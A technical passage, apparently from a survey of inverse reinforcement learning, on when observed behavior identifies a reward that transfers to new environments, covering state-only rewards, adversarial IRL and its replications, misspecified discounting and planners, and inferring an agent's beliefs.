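Larian and colleagues tested the method on 50 layouts of a 6 × 6 grid and 50 of a grid with lava, keeping ten of each for evaluation. The learner's inferred rewards caused no loss in the new layouts of the first grid and almost none in the second, for every kind of feedback. The same amount of randomly selected feedback covered only a small fraction of the inequalities and led to larger losses. The planned method did better because it picked more useful environments and feedback, not because it used more environments. With demonstrations on the plain grid, it used 4.3 environments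 on average, compared with 5.2 for random selection, and with emergency stops on the lava grid it used 12.0 compared with 15.0.

An observer who doesn't know the reward cannot plan this way, because the list of inequalities depends on the reward. The results still suggest how few well-chosen environments may be enough.

The best kind of feedback depends on how much the teacher can give. In one small grid with a budget of five, demonstrations narrowed the weights the most, because each one shows that the expert's action is at least as good as every alternative in every state along the path, while a comparison provides only one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest set of possible rewards, because they can also rank two bad paths against each other, which demonstrations of optimal behavior never do directly.

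## Restricting the form of the reward, and the tests of transfer

An observer who cannot watch the expert in a second environment can instead restrict the form of the reward. The observer can fix the reward for one action in each state, or assume that the reward depends on a list of known features. The most common assumption in machine learning is that the reward is state-only, meaning that it depends on the agent's state and not on its action.

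### Identifying a state-only reward

Every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert has the form r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]. If the reward is state-only, the right side must be the same for every action in a state. Comparing two actions a and b gives

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E_a[v(s′)] − E_b[v(s′)]),

where E_a and E_b are expectations over the next state after each action. The observer can no longer choose v freely, because one action can be better than another only by leading somewhere better.

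Suppose the bus manager pays 2 in each month that begins with a worn engine, whether or not he replaces it, and pays nothing for new engines. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, he replaces 86% of engines, fresh or worn, so the log-odds of replacing are 1.8. Replacing leads to a fresh engine and keeping leads to a worn one, so 1.8 = 0.9(v(fresh) − v(worn)), and a fresh engine is worth 2 more than a worn one. Each choice leads to the same next state whether the current engine is fresh or worn, so this difference can come only from the current month's cost. We can therefore infer from his behavior in one environment that the cost is 2.

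Cao and colleagues worked out when this succeeds in general. Some state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some function v solves the equations above for all states and actions. That reward is unique up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only ones that have the same expected next value under every action in every state. This is also Rolland and colleagues' condition for two discount factors, so if two discount factors would identify an unrestricted reward, one is enough for a state-only reward.

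In the two-room example, the log-odds of 9 give v(L) − v(R) = 10, so a step in L is worth 1 more than a step in R. Without the assumption, the observer had to swap the doors to learn this. The bonus for being in S is still undetermined because no action leads to S, so v(S) is never compared with another value.

### Linked states

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a condition that is easier to check. Two states are linked if there is a state from which the agent can reach either of them in one step. If i is linked to j and j to k, then i is also linked to k. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked.

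When transitions are deterministic, this is equivalent to the exact condition. If one action leads from s to i and another leads from s to j, any change to v that does not affect behavior must have the same value at i and j. When all states are linked, the change must therefore be constant.

In the two-room example, L and R are linked through S, but S is not linked to either of them. If the agent could choose in L between staying and returning to S, all three states would be linked. Fu and colleagues note that adding an action that keeps the agent in place always satisfies the condition if every state is reachable from every other.

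The condition can fail, as it does in the three-state environment with a deadline, where A leads to B or C, B leads only to A, and C leads only to B. B and C are linked, but the agent always goes from B to A and can enter A only from B. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.9 in B and a penalty of 1 in A therefore cancel, so the expert's behavior cannot reveal them. A deadline of five decisions made the state rewards identifiable, but they remain ambiguous without a deadline.

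Linkage is not enough when transitions are random. Cao and colleagues describe an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. All the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. The proof by Fu and colleagues requires all possible next states to have the same potential, but with random transitions, only the average potential of the next states has to be the same for every action. Linkage becomes the right condition again if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. Otherwise, the observer has to check the exact condition by computing a matrix rank.

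### When the reward depends on actions

The observer can test the state-only assumption using one policy. When the exact condition holds, the policy must satisfy |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 constraints for a state-only reward to fit. Two environments place the same number of constraints on an unrestricted reward.

The original bus manager, who pays 3 for a replacement and 2 for a month of repairs, fails the test for a state-only reward. Such a reward would make the log-odds of replacing an engine the same in both states, but they are −1.79 for fresh engines and 0.21 for worn ones. Cao and colleagues suggest solving the equations by least squares in such cases, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. For this manager, least squares gives v(fresh) − v(worn) = −0.87, as if he would rather own a worn engine.

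A reward that depends on actions can also pass the test. Suppose the manager who pays 2 whenever the month begins with a worn engine also pays 3 for each replacement. He replaces 23% of engines, again whether they are fresh or worn, so a state-only reward fits perfectly. The log-odds of replacement are −1.2, and dividing by 0.9 gives v(fresh) − v(worn) = −1.33. The observer concludes that fresh engines cost 1.33 a month more than worn ones, although they actually cost 2 less.

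If the reward can depend only on the state, it cannot include the price of a replacement, so the observer has to explain the manager's reluctance to replace engines by a dislike of fresh engines. This error reverses the prediction for a new environment. If the supplier switches to refurbished engines, a replacement is less likely to leave the manager with a fresh engine, so the state-only reward predicts that he will replace 35% of engines, but he replaces only 11%.

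Observing the manager with refurbished engines would expose the mistake. The log-odds there are −2.1, which would require v(fresh) − v(worn) to be −4.67, and no single state-only reward gives both differences.

### Rewards with few changes or few features

Other restrictions concern how the reward varies over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study a soft-optimal expert that has a deadline and a reward that may change at every step. Even with the deadline, such a reward cannot be identified without further assumptions.

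Their first assumption is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Suppose the price of bus engines rises once during the year. The observer works backward from the last month to find the longest stretch that a single reward can explain. The point where this fails marks a change, and the search starts again from there. Because each stretch extends back as far as possible, no other division of the year has fewer changes. Minimizing the number of changes in a sequence under linear constraints is usually hard, but this procedure solves the problem exactly in polynomial time.

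The method works because whether a single reward can explain a stretch does not depend on the state values at its end. If those values change by δ(s), the observer can add δ(s) to the state values throughout the stretch and shape its reward accordingly, and the reward is still constant over time. (The printed proof adjusts only the reward of the last step, which would make the reward vary within the stretch.)

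The algorithm returns a reward with the fewest changes, but other rewards may have equally few. If several rewards explain the same stretch, the algorithm picks one of them. A stretch of one month shows only which action the manager prefers in each state, so it doesn't show how much worse a worn engine is than a fresh one.

The second assumption is that the rewards at all steps are weighted sums of the same few features. Unlike in the investment model, the observer doesn't know the features. The number of features needed is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the rewards at each time step. Minimizing the rank is hard too, so Shehab and colleagues minimize a convex approximation of it instead. In gridworld examples, they found that their methods gave rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods.

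### How adversarial IRL works

The methods above need the transition law, or an estimate of it. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the linkage condition, needs only demonstrations and a simulator in which to practice. It trains two things together. One is a policy that tries to behave like the expert, and the other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert. The discriminator has the form

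D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a function to be learned. Training repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its paths.
2. Adjust f so that D separates the expert's steps from the learner's.
3. Set the learner's reward to log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the policy for this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

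The term −log π(a|s), summed along a path, supplies the entropy bonus with λ = 1, so the learner is trained toward the soft-optimal policy for f. Training is complete when the learner behaves exactly like the expert. The discriminator can then do no better than D = ½, which means exp(f) = π(a|s), or f = log π(a|s).

If f can be any function of state and action, AIRL therefore ends with the reward made from the policy alone, which never predicts a change in behavior. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

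f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward to keep, and h is a potential that absorbs the shaping. In a deterministic environment, log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) when the true reward is state-only, so at the end of training

g(s) − h(s) + γh(s′) = r(s) − V(s) + γV(s′)

for every possible transition. All the next states that can follow s must have the same value of h − V. If all states are linked, h − V is constant everywhere, and so is g − r. The term g is then the true reward up to a constant, and h is the expert's value function up to a constant. The observer discards h and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

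In the two-room example, log π is about −0.0001 for the left button, −9.0001 for the right button and 0 for waiting. Subtracting the equations for the two buttons gives 0.9(h(L) − h(R)) = 9, and the equations for waiting give g(L) = 0.1h(L) and g(R) = 0.1h(R). So h(L) − h(R) = 10 and g(L) − g(R) = 1, as in reward A.

Leaving the action out of g is essential. If g can depend on the action, it can contain shaping that h fails to absorb, so the split alone does not remove the ambiguity. The proof does not apply when transitions are random, because each observed f is then only a one-sample estimate of the quantity in the derivation.

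### Must a disentangled reward be state-only?

Fu and colleagues also argue that the restriction is necessary, using a theorem that a reward disentangled for all transition laws must be state-only. Shaping defined on transitions is a counterexample to this theorem, because adding it to a state-only reward makes the reward depend on the next state without changing the optimal policies under any transition law.

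The proof relies on a single example, which works like the two-room one. In it, a reward attached to two actions, instead of to the states they lead to, stops working when the actions swap destinations. This shows that one action-dependent reward fails, but the theorem is about all such rewards.

The theorem can be corrected. Suppose a soft-optimal agent with at least two actions has the same policy for the learned reward as for the true one under every law. Then the earlier argument for nearby laws shows that the same potential Φ applies under every law, so the two rewards can differ only by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on each transition.

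So a disentangled reward is the true reward plus a shaping term that depends on the transition. If the reward is not allowed to depend on the next state, the potential Φ must be constant, and the reward equals the true one up to a constant. It then depends only on the state if the true reward does, and on actions if the true reward does. Φ must also be constant if the discount factor can change too.

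Transfer therefore does not require the state-only restriction. The restriction makes it possible to identify the reward from one environment when the true reward depends only on the state.

### The transfer tests of 2018

The AIRL paper, presented at ICLR in 2018, reported three tests. The first used random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the expert earned 1 for any action in one state. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, and a shaped version when g could also depend on the action. The proof for deterministic environments did not cover this test, because the transitions were random. But the exact condition almost certainly held, since there are 48 comparisons between actions and only 15 unknown differences in v.

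In the second test, a point had to move through a small maze to a goal. The only way past a wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the new environment. The third test used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The expert ran forward with all four legs, but in the new environment the two front legs were shrunk and disabled. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

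| Source of the new policy | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The copied policy came from GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy against a discriminator but does not produce a usable reward. GAN-GCL is an adversarial method whose discriminator scores whole trajectories instead of single steps.

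In the maze, the state-only reward closed 98% of the gap between the copied policy and a policy trained on the true reward. For the ant robot, it closed about half. The ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, which the expert had never done, but it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe the transferred behavior as optimal or near-optimal, which fits the maze results better than the ant results.

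Comparing the two versions of AIRL gives the clearest evidence that the restriction helps, since they differ only in the inputs to the reward term g. When g took actions as an input, the learned reward led the point along its old route into the wall, and AIRL did about as badly as the copied policy. The restriction didn't help GAN-GCL, which had trouble learning even the original tasks. In these tests g was also linear in its inputs, while h was a small neural network, so the experiments restricted the reward further than the theory requires.

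The restriction can lower performance when there is no need to transfer. On a standard imitation task with a running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811 for the expert. On three other tasks, the drop was small or absent. The paper does not explain the difference, but a state-only reward cannot include a penalty for effort, which many locomotion tasks have.

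### Replications and harder tests

Later researchers often had trouble with AIRL. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) proposed adjusting a state-only reward until a soft-optimal agent visits each state as often as the expert does. On the disabled ant, this method's reward scored 141.1, and that of an older maximum entropy method scored 145.5. The paper compared these figures with the 2018 scores of 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward. (For the copied policy, it mistakenly gave the 2018 maze score of −29.9 instead of the ant score of −58.8.) The comparison is loose because the 2018 scores came from a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Still, the three methods with state-only rewards had similar scores, all less than half that of the true reward.

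Ni and colleagues also wrote their own version of AIRL, which failed on ordinary imitation tasks even without a change of environment. After extensive tuning, it earned 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and at most 1% on the other three robots. They then trained agents from scratch on the learned rewards in the original environments. Agents trained on f-IRL's rewards earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's return. They tested only one of AIRL's rewards this way, the one for Half-Cheetah, and the agent trained on it earned a slightly negative return.

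This can happen because adversarial training fits the discriminator to the learner's current behavior. Once the learner acts like the expert, the discriminator no longer has to penalize beginners' mistakes, which a new agent makes at first. Fu and colleagues kept samples from the previous 20 rounds of training to reduce this problem.

The disabled ant may also have been a favorable choice. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used the same modified robot but could not train it to walk again with the recovered reward. The paper notes that the original modification also enlarged the two remaining legs, and suggests that these sizes may have made relearning easier.

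Harder tasks lowered the scores further. *oIRL* (2020) placed larger ants and ants with missing limbs in a maze with two turns and in a room with an obstacle to push. Average scores were 0.02 to 0.28 with AIRL's rewards and 0.86 to 0.98 with the true reward. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019) tried AIRL on robots with altered weights and limbs. Its scores on three ants ranged from −62 to −3,253. AIRL did better than behavioral cloning on a heavier swimming robot and on one with altered joints, but on a lighter one it scored 68 and behavioral cloning scored 278.

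Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such failures come from the training algorithm and not from AIRL itself. In the theoretical part of their argument, they claim that AIRL identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities averaged over the expert's actions. They prove that large random matrices almost always meet this condition.

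The condition does not establish identification, because averaging over actions discards the comparisons between them. An environment with one action satisfies the condition whenever the agent can get from every state to every other, although the agent's behavior there reveals nothing about the reward. For γ below 1, the averaged equations have a solution for every possible change to the reward, so they rule out none. Large random environments with several actions probably satisfy the exact condition, but the proof does not show this, and most real environments are not random.

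Zhang and colleagues also make a practical recommendation that does not depend on the rank condition. They recommend learning the reward with an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from what the current policy has just done, and then training a policy in the new environment with an off-policy algorithm, which also reuses older data. They argue that reusing data makes reward learning unstable but speeds up the training of a new policy, and they report that this combination transfers much better.

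Earlier results fit this explanation. AIRL worked in 2018 with an on-policy algorithm, and the two failures in 2020, on the standard robots and on the modified ant, occurred with off-policy versions. But these studies differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Pooling the behavior of many agents

An observer of many agents can restrict how their rewards relate to each other. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies a large group of agents with different rewards in the same environment, such as the users of an online platform. Each user visits only some of the states, so a reward inferred from one user's behavior is unreliable in the states that user didn't visit.

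Tran and colleagues assume that the log-odds of each user's choices are a combination of k patterns shared by all users, where k is much smaller than the number of users. If a user never visits some state, other users' choices there show what values the patterns take, and the user's own choices elsewhere show how to combine them. They make this assumption about choices rather than rewards because an observer can check it against data.

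Pooling solves the problem of missing states but not shaping. Each user's policy still fits many rewards, so the method also assumes that the weights and value of a weighted average of the actions' rewards are known in each state. This assumption serves the same purpose as the economists' assumption about one action's payoff, and a wrong value causes the same kind of error.

Pooling depends on the variety of the observed users. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues deleted the observations that were most informative about one pattern in selected states. The error grew mainly in that pattern, and it grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations without regard to the pattern.

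Their transfer test used a simulated recommender system in which users tire of a topic. In the new environments, the system showed each user less and less of their favorite genre. The pooled method had the highest return throughout. Behavioral cloning nearly matched it when there was no change, but fell behind as the change grew. The return of two methods without pooling fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of the time that a policy spent in states outside the user's old data, while the pooled method's return showed no clear change.

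With 128 users and 500 decisions from each, the correlation between true and inferred rewards in states a user had not visited was as follows.

| Domain | Pooled | One user at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Navigation through four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommendations | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The running time of the slowest part of the computation depends on the number of patterns, not the number of users, so the pooled method was also 4 to 13 times faster at this size than inferring each reward separately with the same procedure. To speed up the computation, Tran and colleagues drop a term that their theory includes, and they found that this hardly affected the inferred rewards. All the users were simulated, and the method has not yet been tested on real behavior.

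### Designing a transfer test

A test of transfer needs a change that makes the old behavior fail. Moving the wall and disabling the legs met this requirement, since the copied policies scored poorly after both changes. The altered environments for the Swimmer robot did not, since a copied policy did better there than every learned reward. Tran and colleagues ran their transfer test in only one of their three domains for a similar reason. In the other two, ordinary behavior already revealed the relevant parts of the reward, and plausible changes did not take the agents anywhere new.

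The result also needs an upper reference point: the score of an agent trained on the true reward in the new environment, with the same algorithm and amount of practice. Without the reference score of 315.5, the ant's 130.3 might look like a complete success. When the reference comes from another study, as it did for the disabled ant, the comparison mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of the training algorithm.

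A third comparison is to train a new agent on the learned reward in the original environment. If that fails, as it did for the 2020 version of AIRL, a failure in the new environment is not evidence about transfer. Small environments don't have this problem, because the researcher can compute the best policy exactly. This was another reason for choosing the recommender system, where any loss had to come from the recovered reward.

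One altered robot is a small sample, and the dispute over the ant's leg sizes shows that results can depend heavily on details. Increasing the change step by step, as in the recommender test, shows where a method begins to fail. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* varies the task as well as the dynamics. Its learner sees one demonstration of a new task, and then the dynamics change while the goal stays the same.

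The maze and ant tests changed the transition law but not the discount factor, so they could not detect shaping defined on transitions. Their tasks, reaching a place and moving forward, were also ones that a state-only reward describes well. Adding a penalty for each action to the expert's reward, and increasing it in steps, would measure how quickly a state-only method's predictions worsen when its main assumption is false.

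## What the results assume about the observed agent

Each environment gives a formula for the reward, and the equations can be solved because the reward cancels when the observer sets the two formulas equal. The method therefore needs an expert that has the same reward in both environments, chooses actions by a rule the observer knows, knows the transition law and adapts fully to each change. A person or a trained network may not meet these conditions, and the equations often have a solution even when the conditions fail.

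### A reward that changes with the environment

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and Villin and colleagues both make the shared reward part of the problem's definition. Suppose that the reward is r in the first environment and r + Δ in the second. The equations become

v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)] = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)) − Δ(s,a).

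If the observer knows Δ, as with a surcharge set by the company, the equations are no harder to solve. If Δ is unknown and unrestricted, the equations don't constrain v₁ and v₂, because every choice of the two satisfies them for some Δ. The observer then has two separate single-environment problems, each with |S| free numbers.

Even a small, ordinary change can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the bus manager's supplier charges 2 for a refurbished engine instead of 3. The manager then replaces 63% of worn engines and 19% of fresh ones. An observer who does not know about the price cut solves the usual equations and obtains the values in the last column below, where a minus sign marks a cost.

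| State | Action | Reward, new engines | Reward, refurbished engines | Inferred shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh | Replace | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Worn | Keep | −2 | −2 | 0.22 |
| Worn | Replace | −3 | −2 | 1.22 |

The inferred reward reproduces both policies exactly, but it implies that the manager profits from repairs. An observer cannot detect this mistake from the constraint that a shared reward imposes on his behavior, because a price that is the same for fresh and worn engines cancels out of that constraint. To see that something is wrong, the observer needs outside knowledge, such as the fact that the price does not depend on the old engine's condition.

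A reward that never changes can also appear to shift if it depends on the next state and the observer writes it as r(s,a). Suppose the agent in the two-room example earns 9 each time it enters L from S, and nothing otherwise. Its log-odds of pressing left are 9 with the original doors and −9 after the swap, so the observer infers a reward of 1 for each step in L. This inferred reward predicts the agent's choices correctly as long as L has no exit. If the agent can choose in L between staying and returning to S, the inferred reward predicts that it stays 76% of the time, but it leaves about 99% of the time because it earns 9 each time it comes back.

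### An unknown degree of randomness

If λ is unknown but the same in every environment, the observer recovers r/λ, which is harmless for most purposes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an observer with the wrong λ still ranks all policies in the observed environment correctly. Getting λ wrong is the only mistake about a soft-optimal expert that always preserves this ranking.

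λ may differ between environments, which is a more serious problem. A person may, for example, choose more erratically in an unfamiliar setting. In the bus example, the observer can correct for this using the manager's behavior. His log-odds of keeping a fresh engine exceed those of keeping a worn one by 2/λ in either environment. If the difference fell from 2 to 1 when the refurbished engines arrived, a doubling of λ would explain it. But the observer would then have used the only constraint to estimate the change in λ, and could no longer check whether the reward had stayed the same.

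### A slightly wrong rule of choice

A Boltzmann-rational expert ignores the future bonuses for randomness that a soft-optimal expert counts. If the bus manager were Boltzmann-rational and the observer assumed he was soft-optimal, the two-environment equations would be off by a tolerable amount, giving a repair cost of 2.11 instead of 2 and a replacement cost of 2.81 instead of 3.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares how much error three assumptions about the agent's behavior tolerate in a single environment. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality recovers a reward with the right optimal policies from any agent that gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often. Assuming strict optimality tolerates no error, and assuming soft-optimality tolerates some, but less than assuming Boltzmann-rationality.

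These guarantees require the right discount factor and transition law. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that nearly correct values do not guarantee nearly correct policies. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, then for some true rewards the inferred reward is at a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, which is typical of two unrelated rewards. The same holds for the transition law if rewards may depend on the next state. The result for the discount factor matters because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

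Like the earlier worst-case results, this one relies on large amounts that nearly cancel. With the bus manager's ordinary costs, an observer who assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9 infers a repair cost of 2.01. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding the bad cases from the set of rewards, and add that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

They also show that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. If R is any reward that ranks some policies above others, then εR and −εR rank them in opposite orders, but for small ε both make the expert act almost at random. Requiring rewards to be large does not prevent this, because the observer can add a large shaping term to each reward without changing the behavior.

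*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to slightly suboptimal experts by adding an error term. In Villin and colleagues' result, this term is proportional to the expert's suboptimality, but the constant of proportionality can be huge when the environments are similar. In the two-state example with β = 0.01, the best policy uses one action 49.8% of the time in state 0. An expert who uses it 50.2% of the time loses only about 0.0001 in total return, but its behavior exactly fits the opposite reward, which transfers very badly.

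### Discounting that changes with delay

People often violate exponential discounting systematically. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps the weight 1/(1 + kt), often describes human choices better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the consequences with an example about a gym.

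Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying and exercising is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

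What the person does depends on how they deal with the reversal.

| Type | Reasoning | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Follows the original plan | Buys a membership and exercises |
| Naïve | Expects to follow the plan, then reconsiders | Buys a membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Foresees the change of mind | Goes home at once |

All three have the same reward and discount function. An observer who assumed the naïve person was a strictly optimal exponential discounter would have to conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for memberships, or even enjoys it.

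The reward can remain ambiguous even when the type and the discount function are known. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of the three types in environments that always end after a limited number of steps. For the naïve and sophisticated types, they show that behavior determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, which depends on the transition law and has no simple formula. For all three types, the rewards that fit the behavior do not all give an exponential discounter the same optimal policies, unless its γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away. With k = 1 this weight is ½. The result holds in every such environment where actions affect the next state, apart from the ending. A machine meant to pursue the person's goals without the reversals therefore could not learn which policy to follow from their behavior in these environments.

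These theorems concern a single environment. Observing the agent in a second can help even if the observer assumes the wrong discount function. Suppose the two rooms close after ten steps and the agent, which wants to be in L, discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. The ten steps have a total weight of 2.02, so the log-odds of pressing left are 2.02 with the original doors and −2.02 after the swap. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 uses a weight of 5.86. This observer still correctly infers that the agent doesn't care about the buttons, but estimates the reward for a step in L as 0.34 instead of 1.

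The error in scale matters when the delays change. If the rooms close after two steps and entering L carries a penalty of 0.7, the agent gains 0.83 from being in L and usually enters. The observer predicts a gain of 0.59 and expects the agent to stay out more often than not.

### When the rule itself is unknown

The rule linking reward to behavior may be completely unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this rule a planner. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy p(R), so it includes all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and must infer both p and R from it.

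Without assumptions about the planner, nothing about the reward can be inferred from the policy. For any reward and any policy, there is a planner that maps that reward to that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine then does on the person's behalf, its loss would be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the person's policy.

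A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the policy also generates it, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum:

- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
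- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

The true pair is probably more complicated, because it must also specify which of the person's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. They point out, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and that a full account would need to explain why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

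Preferring simple explanations also cannot distinguish a reward from its negative. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that does for any reward R what p would do for −R. Then −p with the reward −R produces the same policy as p with R, and describing it takes only a few more symbols. The bus manager's behavior could therefore come from a competent planner who dislikes repair bills or from one who likes them and plans as badly as possible.

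Armstrong and Mindermann say that observing the person in more environments need not resolve this ambiguity. To see why, let p(M,R) be the policy that the planner produces in environment M. The negated pair gives

(−p)(M,−R) = p(M,R)

for every M, so no change of environment can distinguish the two. A planner that ignores the reward also survives if it can prescribe a different policy for each environment. Its shortest description is at most slightly longer than that of the true pair, since it can run the true planner on the true reward internally.

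Observing the agent in more environments does eliminate some candidates. A planner that considers only immediate rewards behaves the same way under every transition law, so it is ruled out if the agent switches buttons when the doors swap. Soft-optimality can also be ruled out, if no single reward makes the agent's behavior soft-optimal in every environment. But whenever soft-optimality with reward R fits the behavior, its negation with −R fits too.

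The observer therefore needs assumptions about what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is that a person usually tries to get more reward, not less. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share such assumptions.

Some researchers write specific biases into the planner, such as short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting, and infer the strength of those biases along with the reward. Others start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the data. Researchers can also infer the planner from behavior when they already know the reward, for example by paying people for their choices in a task where nothing else matters to them. This assumes that people value the payments as intended and plan the same way in other settings.

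### False beliefs about the environment

Economists and IRL researchers usually assume that the expert's beliefs about the transition law are correct. Suppose instead that the expert is soft-optimal for a law it believes in, and write Ê for expectations under that belief and E for expectations under the true law. Its policy satisfies

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Ê[v(s′)] − v(s).

An observer who uses the true law can explain this policy by the reward

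r(s,a) + γ(Ê[v(s′)] − E[v(s′)]).

The false belief looks like a bonus for actions whose results the expert overestimates and a penalty for those it underestimates.

In the two-room example, suppose the agent does not know that the doors have been swapped. It still wants to reach L, so it presses left with log-odds of 9 in both environments. The observer solves x + 9y = 9 and x − 9y = 9 and obtains x = 9 and y = 0. This is reward B, under which the agent likes the left button and does not care about the rooms.

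If the agent's beliefs about an environment are partly wrong, the inferred reward will be partly wrong too. Suppose the bus manager thinks that 75% of refurbished engines are still fresh after a month, when the true figure is 50%. The formula for the second environment then makes a replacement look 0.32 cheaper than it is. Solving the equations for both environments magnifies this error. The inferred repair cost is 1.28 instead of 2, and the inferred cost of replacing a fresh engine is 2.35 instead of 3. The manager's behavior still satisfies the constraint for a shared reward, so checking that constraint would not reveal the error.

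*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's model of the world, including how it assigns rewards, as unknown. It considers which actions the agent might take after its environment changes, under any of the models the observer cannot rule out.

### Inferring beliefs from behavior under known rewards

An observer who knows the agent's rewards can try to infer its beliefs. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, do this for agents trained to pursue several goals, using the action values that the agents have learned. If a goal gives the reward r(s′) for arriving in s′, then

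Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s′) + γV(s′)],

with the sum over next states. The observer knows everything here except the probabilities P, and each goal provides one more linear equation for them. With random transitions, |S| suitable goals determine the agent's implicit transition law. With deterministic transitions, a single typical goal is enough, because the observer only has to find the next state whose value matches.

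The method often needs fewer goals than the theory requires. In a grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when moves were deterministic, four were enough when there was wind, and 20 were enough when the agent could teleport at random. For a simulated robot arm, four goals were enough. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies inside the recovered model to reach certain speeds. These policies were close to optimal, even though the original agent had only learned to reach positions.

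Most observers see actions, not action values. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) asks what an observer could learn from knowing the optimal actions for every possible reward r(s,a). This information does not determine the whole transition law. Here are two beliefs about an environment with two states, two actions and γ = 0.5.

| State | Action | Chance of state 1 next, first belief | Chance of state 1 next, second belief |
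|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | b | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | a | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | b | 40% | 75% |

Agents with these beliefs choose the same actions for every reward r(s,a). Switching from a to b raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 20 percentage points under the first belief and by 25 under the second. But the difference in value between the two states is only 0.8 times as large under the second belief. Since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, the switch changes expected future value by the same amount under both beliefs. Soft-optimal agents with these beliefs would also have identical action frequencies.

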